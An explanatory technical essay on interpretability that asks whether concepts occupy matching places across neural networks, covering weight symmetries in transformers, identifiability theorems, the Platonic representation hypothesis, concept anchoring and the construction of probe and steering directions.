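# Locating Concepts Across AI Models by the Geometry of Their Weights and Activations

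## What it means for a concept to have a place in a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. One proposal in the field is that a concept, such as positive sentiment or French text, occupies a definite region of a network's internal space. If that region is consistent across networks, someone who has found the concept in one model knows roughly where to look in the next. This could save a lot of work, because finding a concept usually takes labelled examples and a round of experiments, and developers keep releasing new models. But two networks generally use different internal coordinates, so "the same place" needs a definition before anyone can test whether a concept occupies the same place in both.

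### Weights, activations and seeds

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the results, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. A complete setting of the weights is a point in *weight space*, which has one dimension for each weight, or billions of dimensions for a large language model.

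Activations are the numbers a layer produces while the network processes an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. For example, in a layer with three units, or neurons, a review that praises a film might produce the activation vector (1, 0, 3), and a review that pans it might produce (1, 2, −1). Both are points in the layer's three-dimensional *activation space*, and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, −2, 4). If averages over many positive and negative reviews give about the same difference, that vector is a candidate for the direction of positive sentiment in this layer. The arithmetic is the same in real layers, which have thousands of units.

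Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep a running vector for each word or word fragment in the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream* and often look for concepts there.

A random number, the *seed*, sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different model instances.

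### Concepts and functions

A concept is something a network represents, while a function, in the sense used here, is something it computes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an example of both in the image classifier InceptionV1. A neuron in one of the later-middle layers responds to cars, and its incoming weights favour windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. The concept of a car appears in the activations, while the function is the wiring in the weights that combines windows with wheels. The paper calls such wiring a circuit.

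In the next layer, there is no car neuron, because the network spreads the car concept over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The concept is now represented by a *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Two networks can also represent cars along matching directions but compute them through different wiring, so a match between concepts does not establish a match between functions.

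### The linear representation hypothesis

Most attempts to locate concepts assume that a concept's place is a direction. Elhage and colleagues popularised this wording in 2022: "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". Formally, the assumption is that a concept has a fixed vector φ, and that the product φᵀh(x) measures how strongly the concept is present in input x, where h(x) is the activation vector. With φ = (0, −2, 4), the two film reviews above score 12 and −8.

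Researchers disagree about how much of a network this describes. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested shells. The circle lies in a plane, so the weekdays still have a place in the model, though not a single direction. The weak version is much harder to refute because no single failure counts against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

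The word "linear" also covers several properties. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three: a simple classifier (a *probe*) can read the concept from the activations, adding a vector to the activations (*steering*) can change the output, and activations are sums of such vectors. One of these can hold without another. A probe may separate images with a property from images without it, but *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept.

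Whether a linear probe finds a concept can depend even on how the concept is labelled. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the stones were labelled black or white, but 99% in the fourth layer when they were labelled "my stone" or "your stone". Someone who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

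Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature definition and dataset. They add that evidence for such a claim in one model does not guarantee that it holds in another with different training data or architecture. So the linear representation hypothesis, even where it holds, describes how concepts are arranged within each model, but not whether those arrangements match across models.

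### Four claims about "the same place"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that to generalise beyond one trained model, a researcher must specify which changes of coordinates only change the description. The more changes the researcher ignores, the less "the same place" means. Four versions of "the same place" are worth distinguishing.

1. The concept has the same raw coordinates in both models. If positive sentiment is (0, −2, 4) in model A, it is (0, −2, 4), or close to it, in model B.
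2. The concept has the same place after removing symmetries. A *symmetry* is a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs exactly as they were. Swapping the first and third neurons of a layer, along with all their connections, is one. It turns (0, −2, 4) into (4, −2, 0). The cosine between those two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is only 0.2, although the two networks behave identically on every input.
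3. The concept has the same place under a fitted linear map. A researcher runs the same inputs, called *anchors*, through both models, fits the matrix that best carries A's activations to B's, and uses it to carry the concept across. The matrix may stretch and shear the space in ways that no symmetry of the network permits.
4. Only the relations among concepts are the same. "Wonderful" lies nearer to "excellent" than to "dreadful" in both models, but nothing follows about the coordinates of any of them.

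Claim 2 can be stated precisely for weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups together all weight settings that are related by symmetries, so all reshuffled copies of a network become the same point. The set of these groups is the *quotient space*, and under claim 2 the comparison takes place there rather than in raw weight space.

Under Claim 3, the more kinds of change we allow when matching two models, the less we can say about the geometry they share. Yao and colleagues order these changes from most to least restrictive. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve lengths and angles. If uniform rescaling is also allowed, only angles are preserved. General affine maps, which can shear, preserve neither, though they keep straight lines straight and don't change the dimension of subspaces. Someone who needs a shearing map to match two models therefore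 can't report that two concepts are at the same angle in both.

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept must be transformed by different formulas, even if both are lists of 4,096 numbers. If activations change by h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps its readout wᵀh unchanged. The two formulas give the same result when A is a rotation, but not when it is a shear.

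The four claims are ordered by how much a person searching a new model would learn from each, so the order doesn't strictly follow logical strength. If all the inner products among items matched exactly across two models, a rotation would map one set of vectors onto the other, which is more than claim 3 requires. Claim 4 still comes last because researchers often test it with looser relations, such as which items are nearest neighbours, and because relations alone don't show where a concept is in the model.

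### Three kinds of model pair

How plausible each claim is depends on what the two models share. They may be fine-tuned from one base model, meaning that developers trained them further from the same starting weights. They may share an architecture and differ in their seeds. Or they may come from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Before any test, the prospects look like this:

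| Claim | One base | Different seeds | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same raw coordinates | Plausible after light fine-tuning | Implausible | Often undefined |
| 2. Same place after removing symmetries | Plausible | Plausible | Undefined for whole networks |
| 3. Same place under a fitted linear map | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible in part |
| 4. Same relations among concepts | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

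A fine-tuned copy inherits its coordinates from the base model. Neuron 417 in the copy began as neuron 417 in the base, and a short period of further training is unlikely to move its function to another neuron. This presumption can fail. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning preserves the agreement between two models' vectors for the same input but reduces their agreement on the directions between inputs. Concept directions are usually differences between the vectors for different inputs, so this finding bears on them directly.

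Training does not favour one ordering of the neurons over another, so two runs with different seeds would match neuron for neuron only by coincidence. The natural fix is to remove such symmetries before comparing the models. This can work completely only if both runs learned the same function, which they may not have.

Raw vectors from models in different families often cannot be compared at all, because they differ in length. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) maps activations from larger "teacher" language models into smaller "student" ones. The largest teacher has activation vectors of 8,192 numbers, far longer than the students'. The models also differ in depth, so the paper matches layers by relative position, for instance three quarters of the way through each network. A rectangular matrix can map between vectors of unequal length, which a symmetry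 cannot do because it acts within a single architecture.

### Where the idea came from

An early version comes from machine translation. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text and noticed that the vectors for the words one to five formed similar shapes in both languages. They paired the 5,000 most frequent words with their dictionary translations, as vectors (xᵢ, zᵢ), and fitted the matrix W that minimises Σ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖². To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and picked the word with the nearest vector in the other language. In their large English-to-Spanish experiment, the correct translation ranked first for 53% of the test words and in the top five for 75%. The "almost 90%" in their abstract covers only the roughly half of the words with the highest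 confidence scores. This is claim 3 applied to word vectors rather than to the layers of a deep network.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The paper paired neurons across networks by how closely their activations correlated. Some first-layer neurons had near-perfect partners, while for others the best available correlation was about 0.3. Small groups of neurons covered the same subspaces in different networks, although the individual neurons within a group did not match. Reordering neurons therefore recovered only part of the correspondence between networks, and the rest required a looser match, such as one between groups of neurons.

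Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general conjecture, *universality*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It covers functions as well as concepts. They called their evidence anecdotal, and it was mainly a few low-level detectors, such as those for curves, found repeatedly in different vision models. Universality is weaker than all four claims above in one respect, because a counterpart can exist in the second model even if no one has a way to find it.

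*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach a shared optimum, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

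Huh and colleagues' definition makes this a version of claim 4. They describe a representation f by its *kernel*, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, which measures how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs, and they compare kernels across models. They also offer a candidate for the kernel that models converge to. In an idealized world of discrete events, each observation, whether picture or sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. Certain networks that learn to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs will then end up with a kernel equal, up to a constant, to the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. How often they occur together depends on the events and not on whether they are observed as pictures or sentences, so an image model and a text model arrive at the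 same kernel. The argument holds strictly only when observations lose no information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions and photographs do lose some.

### What success would allow, and what sceptics doubt

Suppose a team has labelled thousands of conversations as honest or deceptive and used them to train a probe on one model. If raw coordinates carry over to the next model, the team can copy the probe directly. If the coordinates differ only by symmetries, the team must first align the two networks. If the models are related by a fitted map, the team can run the same unlabelled text through both, fit the map to the paired activations, and use it to convert the probe. If the models share only relations, the team gets hints about where to look but no probe. Steering vectors would transfer in similar ways. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features"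 if universality held in its strongest form. If it mostly failed, they expected researchers to concentrate on a few important models and hope those stopped changing every year.

Sceptics question both what the reported alignment shows and how it is measured. Olah and colleagues themselves warned that correlated features need not be the same feature. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, for example, will often respond to the same pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the broader worry that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlation rather than a common reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that similarity metrics give conflicting results and that researchers have no consensus on what representations are supposed to be converging to. In Huh and colleagues' own comparison of language and vision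 models, the alignment score rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

A map that works on its own anchors may fail when the subject changes, which is the most practical concern for anyone hoping to move a probe between models. Armstrong and colleagues fitted linear maps on questions about truthfulness and then applied them to arithmetic problems. The maps predicted the second model's activations far worse than guessing the average would have (a mean R² of −3.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 matches the average).

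## Why two trained models use different coordinates

The network f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x) has one input x and two hidden units, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1 and its outgoing weights are 2 and 3, so its coordinates in weight space are (1, −1, 2, 3). Swapping the two units gives (−1, 1, 3, 2). The function is the same, because the order of a sum doesn't matter, but the two points are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. Averaging the two points gives (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5). Both incoming weights are now zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

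A layer of width h has h! orderings, which is 2 for two units, 3,628,800 for ten, and more than 10^13,000 for 4,096. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so a network with L hidden layers of this width has (h!)^L equivalent settings from reordering alone. Relu units can also be rescaled continuously. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged, because relu(2x) = 2·relu(x). The settings that compute f therefore form curves and surfaces in weight space. Han and colleagues connect this redundancy to the flat valleys of the loss landscape, where many distinct minima compute the same function.

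### The symmetries of a transformer

Transformers have more symmetries than this. Li and Shen (2026) write them out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* to line up the weights of separately trained models. In the formulas below, X is a matrix with one row per token (a word or word fragment), and weight matrices multiply it from the right.

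The feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, works like the two-unit network. It computes φ(XW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where φ acts on each number individually. For any permutation matrix P, replacing W₁ with W₁P, b₁ with b₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂ reorders the hidden units without changing the output.

Attention, which moves information between tokens, consists of several heads whose outputs add up. Head i has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix, and contributes

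softmax(XW_Q,i (XW_K,i)ᵀ / √dₕ) · XW_V,i W_O,i,

where dₕ is the length of its query vectors. The softmax turns the query-key scores into weights that sum to one. Reordering the heads only reorders the sum, provided each head's four matrices move together. Han and colleagues file head permutation under changes that alter the function in a predictable way, but in this formula the function doesn't change at all.

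The coordinates inside each attention head are also arbitrary. Queries and keys affect the output only through their inner products, so replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The value and output matrices appear only as a product, so replacing W_V with W_V N and W_O with N⁻¹W_O has no effect either, for any invertible N. A single coordinate of a query vector therefore means nothing by itself, but two models could have the product W_Q W_Kᵀ in common.

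Li and Shen note that position encodings can restrict these symmetries. RoPE, a common one, rotates pairs of query and key coordinates after the projection and before the inner product, by an angle that depends on the token's position. M must then commute with all of these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale within each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 16,384 to 128. RoPE does not restrict the symmetry between the value and output matrices.

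Many recent models use gated feed-forward layers, (φ(XW_gate) ⊙ XW_up)W_down, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For any invertible diagonal matrix S, replacing W_up with W_up S and W_down with S⁻¹W_down rescales the hidden units without changing the layer's output. W_gate has to stay the same because its output passes through φ.

The last symmetry acts on the residual stream. We can multiply everything that writes to the stream by gG, and everything that reads from it by Gᵀ, without changing the model's outputs. Here G is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and g is a positive number. Every residual vector x becomes gxG. All layers must share the same G and g, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received.

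Rotating the residual stream is the only symmetry in the list that changes the direction of a concept there. The others rearrange what happens inside a layer. Separately trained transformers are rarely exact symmetric copies, but if two were, a single rotation would map every concept direction in one to the matching direction in the other, at every layer.

### Why normalization leaves only a rotation and a scale

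Normalization greatly limits how the residual stream's coordinates can change without affecting the model's output. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so without normalization, multiplying the writes by any invertible matrix B and the reads by B⁻¹ would leave the output the same. Models normalize the stream before these matrices read it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to the vector's length.

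The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and a rotation preserves both lengths. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. Normalization then divides the two vectors by different amounts, which no fixed matrix later in the model can undo. The only matrices B that avoid this are those that multiply every vector's length by the same factor g. They satisfy BBᵀ = g²I and are exactly the orthogonal matrices times a scale. For a stream of width 4,096, this restriction reduces the number of free parameters in B from 16,777,216 to 8,386,561.

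RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each coordinate. These gains can move into the next matrix W, because multiplying by the gains and then by W is the same as multiplying once by diag(γ)W. The norm then no longer singles out the axes. Li and Shen use a conversion by Ashkboos and colleagues that also handles LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries as well. The conversion moves that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

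Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, start from a wider set of coordinate changes. They change the basis at one layer by any invertible matrix and absorb the inverse into all the later blocks. The model still computes the same function, but unless the matrix is orthogonal up to scale, the later blocks now contain a skewed normalization that a standard transformer doesn't have. The restriction to matrices that are orthogonal up to scale therefore applies to two models with the same architecture, but models from different families need not differ only by a rotation.

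### Privileged bases

A basis is *privileged* when the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions. The hidden layer of a feed-forward block has a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, applying relu to (1, −1) and then rotating by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71), but rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which relu leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, the next matrix cannot in general undo a rotation applied before relu. It therefore makes sense to study single neurons in such a layer and to look for matching neurons in another network.

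The residual stream has no operation of this kind. Once the gains are multiplied into the next matrix, nothing in the architecture makes the stream's 417th coordinate more likely to have a meaning than any other direction.

Training may still favour the axes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights downhill along the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates every step too. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 1). On its first step, Adam moves both weights by the same amount, along (1, 1), which is 39° away from the gradient. If the axes were rotated so that the same gradient became (10.05, 0), Adam would move straight along it. Two runs that start as rotated copies of each other can therefore stop being rotated copies after one step.

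This argument shows that Adam can break the rotational symmetry, but not how strongly it does so in a given model. We can check this by comparing activations along the coordinate axes with those along random directions. If extreme values are much more common along the axes, the basis is privileged in practice.

Even a strong effect would not put concepts at the same coordinates in two models. Adam treats all axes alike, so reordering the axes or flipping their signs just reorders or flips its update steps in the same way. A concept might then align with an axis in both models, but with coordinate 12 in one and coordinate 3,050 in the other.

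### What equal outputs guarantee

Identifiability theory asks how different two models' internal vectors can be when their outputs agree.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this question for models whose predicted probability p(y|x) is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)). Most classifiers and language models trained with cross-entropy (the standard loss, which penalizes low probability on the correct answer) have this form. In a language model, f(x) is the final hidden vector for the text x, and g(y) is the vector that the output layer stores for token y.

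The proof is short. Suppose models 1 and 2 assign the same probabilities to everything. Then for any two tokens a and b they also agree on the ratio p(a|x)/p(b|x). Taking logarithms removes the normalizing sum and leaves

(g₁(a) − g₁(b))ᵀ f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))ᵀ f₂(x).

If the hidden vectors have length M, we can choose M token pairs and put each model's differences into the columns of a matrix, L₁ for the first model and L₂ for the second. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x), and if both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ f₂(x). The matrix (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ is the same for every x, so the two representations differ by one invertible linear map.

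The invertibility requirement, called the *diversity condition*, needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 768 numbers, so it has more than enough possible outputs. An image classifier with ten classes and a final vector of 512 numbers has too few, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem also assumes that the two models assign exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, and it covers only the last layer before the output. It gives no guarantee for the middle layers, where interpretability researchers often look for concepts. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how well linear combinations of one model's activations correlated with those of another. The last layer matched better than the three earlier layers they tried, as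 the theory would suggest. In smaller experiments on images, the linear match improved with more data and larger networks.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

The guarantee of a linear relation assumes that two models give exactly equal probabilities, which no two training runs do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence while their final vectors are far from any linear relation. KL divergence is the average difference between the models' log-probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities.

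The construction starts with a model in which each label has its own direction and inputs form clusters near the direction of their label. The second model has the same clusters in a shuffled arrangement, so each cluster has different neighbours. Both models give each input the same top label. As the label vectors grow longer, both put nearly all the probability on that label, so their disagreement about the other labels adds little to the KL divergence between their outputs. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut this divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations after the best linear matching stayed at about 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match.

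Two trained models use different coordinates because training puts little pressure on the log-ratios of very unlikely tokens, while Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on the log-ratios of all tokens. For example, if one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio changes by 6.9, but the token adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence.

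Nielsen and colleagues also trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one pair, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in the first model and between automobiles and horses in the second. The two models had nearly the same loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the correlation after linear matching was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1) and the hidden vectors had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes. The result still shows that equal performance is a poor guide to equal representations.

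The same paper defines a distance that does limit how much the representations can differ. It compares the models' rescaled log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so a model with M = 768 would need ε under 0.00065.

Nielsen and colleagues measured this distance only in small networks. On a toy classification task with twenty seeds per width, wider networks ended up a smaller distance apart and had more similar representations.

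### Objectives that leave only a rotation

Some training objectives give a stronger guarantee because their losses depend on distances. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from *positive pairs*, inputs that the developer treats as two views of the same thing, such as two captions of a photograph. One term of the loss pulls the vectors of a pair together, and a second stops all the vectors from collapsing to a point. In the simplest version, the second term forces the coordinates to have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. Rotations preserve both the distances and this condition, but shears don't. Some contrastive methods, which also push unrelated inputs apart, have losses of the same form.

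Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that JEPAs trained separately on images, text or other modalities learn the same representation up to one rotation each. The assumptions are strong:

- The world has finitely many states, and every observation determines its state.
- Positive pairs link the same states equally often in every modality.
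- Training reaches the exact optimum, as if on unlimited data.
- That optimum is unique up to rotation.

The paper gives a sufficient condition for the last assumption, based on a suitably normalized matrix of how often each state is paired with each other state. When the matrix's eigenvalues are sorted from largest to smallest, the k-th eigenvalue after the trivial first one must be strictly larger than the next, where k is the number of dimensions in the representation.

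Li (2026) argues in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that this condition fails under the most natural reading of "two observations of one scene". If both views always show the same state and each view determines it, the two vectors in a pair are identical whatever function of the state the model computes. The pulling term is then zero for every candidate, so training does not favor any of them, and two optimal models may have nothing in common. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the optimal solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, and rotations of a single solution account for only 28 of them.

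Li's argument is easy to verify. It doesn't refute the theorem, whose formal statement allows pairs that link different but related states, but it shows that the result depends on those links. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge the other difficulty, that a real caption describes only part of a photograph, so their caption experiments are evidence of alignment where the proof's conditions don't hold.

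LeJEPA is a JEPA variant that pushes its vectors toward a Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports that it recovers Gaussian latent variables (the hidden quantities that generate the data) up to a rotation, and that recovery is best when those variables are Gaussian. Because a rotation still mixes the variables, *DSReg* (2026) treats recovering each one separately, up to relabelling and sign, as a stronger goal.

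Language models train with cross-entropy, so only the linear guarantee applies to them, and it requires the two models' outputs to be exactly equal. The linear map can include shearing, so angles between directions in one model may not match those in the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether a rotation is nearly enough in practice.

### Empathy in three language models

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked in three trained language models for a direction representing the willingness to set aside a task to help someone in need. Two other language models wrote 50 pairs of responses, each with one empathic and one task-focused response to the same scenario. Cadile used 35 pairs to compute a mean difference in each of the three models and tested the resulting directions on the other 15.

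Detection worked in all three models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen empathic text scores higher than a randomly chosen task-focused one. At the best layer, it was 1.00 for both Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.996 for Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama without safety training. Removing 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts left Phi-3's score at 1.00. However, the test set is small. Random directions in Phi-3 averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some separated the texts quite well by luck.

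Since the three directions have different numbers of coordinates (3,072, 3,584 and 4,096), Cadile compared the probes' scores on twelve new texts written by Phi-3. Scores from Phi-3's probe correlated with human ratings of empathy at r = 0.71. The reported cross-model agreement was r = −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's.

This test doesn't support Cadile's explanation that agreement was low because the models use different coordinates. Each probe reads its own model's activations, and rotating both that model's residual stream and the probe would leave the probe's scores unchanged. If all three probes had captured the same concept, their scores should therefore have agreed. Either the probes captured different things, or twelve texts were too few to tell. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −0.61 to 0.53 around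 −0.06 and from about −0.44 to 0.68 around 0.18.

Some evidence also suggests that the probes measure something other than empathy. All of Phi-3's scores on the twelve texts were negative, and Cadile suggests that the model's probe may detect the absence of task focus. Steering also differed between the models. Adding or subtracting the direction had the intended effect in 65.3% of cases in Qwen and 61.7% in Phi-3. In Dolphin, adding it worked 94.4% of the time, but subtracting it produced empty or repetitive text. Near-perfect probes in several models are therefore weak evidence that the models share a concept, even before anyone tries to match their coordinates.

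### Fixing a concept's place during training

An alternative to searching for a concept is to decide where it will go. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, do this by adding terms to the training loss. Their models are autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short vector and then reconstruct it. The method scales that vector z to length one and uses three terms:

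- The task loss is the ordinary reconstruction error.
- The separation term is the average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples in a batch. The high power penalizes vectors that nearly coincide and ignores the rest, which spreads the examples out.
- The anchor term is 1 − z·v, where v is the direction chosen for the concept. It applies only to the few examples that carry the concept's label.

For concepts that need more than one direction, such as hue, a variant penalizes any part of z outside a chosen set of coordinates.

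The anchor term breaks the rotational symmetry because it changes under any rotation that moves v, but rotations that leave v fixed remain free. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, one anchor would remove 4,095 of the 8,386,560 rotational degrees of freedom. One concept would then have a known direction, while the directions of the others would still depend on the training run.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on colours given as red, green and blue values. They anchored red to the first coordinate with about 83 labelled examples, or 0.09% of the training data, and trained 60 models with different seeds for each experiment. Removing the first coordinate's contribution from z should make the model reconstruct red badly without affecting unrelated colours. In the model they selected, the reconstruction error for red rose by 0.284, close to the 0.25 expected if red turned grey, while the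 errors for lime and purple did not change. Across all 60 seeds, a colour's similarity to red explained on average 95% of the variation in how much its error rose, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Red could therefore be removed through the same raw coordinate in every run, which would not normally be possible in independently trained models without anchoring.

Permanent removal was less reliable. In the first design, deleting the weights attached to the first coordinate also damaged cyan, red's opposite. A second design added terms that pushed other colours away from that coordinate, and its best model lost only red. But its results varied much more between seeds, and some runs failed completely.

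These networks are tiny, with four or five dimensions in the compressed vector and hidden layers of 10 or 16 units. Colour labels are also unambiguous, unlike labels for deception or empathy. Fraser and Wielopolski leave transformers to future work, which would require choosing which layers to constrain and how to label individual tokens. Anchoring also requires control over training, so it cannot help with existing models. Two developers would have to agree on the anchors for their models to share them.

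## Finding a concept's geometry in one model

Developers trained nearly all existing models without anchors, so anyone who wants to know where such a model represents a concept has to search for it. The search has five steps: collecting texts with and without the concept, choosing which activations to record, computing a direction from them, testing the direction on new texts, and pushing the activations along it to see whether the output changes. Mistakes in these steps carry over into every later comparison between models.

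### From labelled texts to a direction

The labelled texts form a *contrast set*. For truthfulness, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers. Each text combined a question with one of its answers. The same question appears with both true and false answers, so the two classes cover the same topics. For sentiment, the paper used the first 120 words of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews.

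A model computes a residual-stream vector for every token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose a position and a layer. Sadeghi and Becker used the vector at the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. When they instead scored every token with the same direction and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. They chose the layer in advance, about 44% of the way through each model.

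The simplest direction is the *mean difference*, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation vector of the texts with the concept and μ₀ is the average of those without it. This ignores how much the vectors vary within each class. The *covariance-adjusted discriminant* takes that variation into account:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies, and which coordinates vary together, among texts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of Δμ that lie along noisy directions. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that limits this adjustment. Σ has thousands of rows and columns, and researchers often estimate it from fewer texts than that, so it has no inverse and some λ is usually necessary. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches that of the mean difference.

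The researcher then computes the score wᵀh for texts not used in the estimate and checks how well it separates the classes. Sadeghi and Becker split TruthfulQA by question, so no question appeared in both halves. Good separation means that the concept is readable along w. To test whether the model uses that direction, the researcher steers with w and measures the change in the output.

### Why the best probe may steer poorly

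Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Its activations average (0, 0) on texts without the concept and (2, 1) on texts with it, so Δμ = (2, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, because it also varies with the text's topic, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, Σ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, and with λ = 0 the discriminant is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

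The discriminant is the better probe because it relies mainly on the less noisy second coordinate. If the activations are normally distributed, its AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference.

To steer a typical text without the concept into a typical text with it, we have to add the mean difference, (2, 1). A push of the same length along the discriminant adds about (0.28, 2.22), which barely changes the first coordinate and moves the second more than two standard deviations past the average for texts with the concept. This push will do little if later layers rely on the first coordinate, but it will steer better than the mean difference if they rely only on the second. We need an experiment to find out which direction steers better in a real model.

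Sadeghi and Becker ran this experiment on instruction-tuned models from three families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model and concept, they computed w at 13 values of λ and tested each resulting direction, along with the mean difference, both as a probe and as a steering vector. A stronger push can change the output just by disrupting the model, so they compared directions at pushes with equal side effects. They measured side effects as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the *answer margin*, the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

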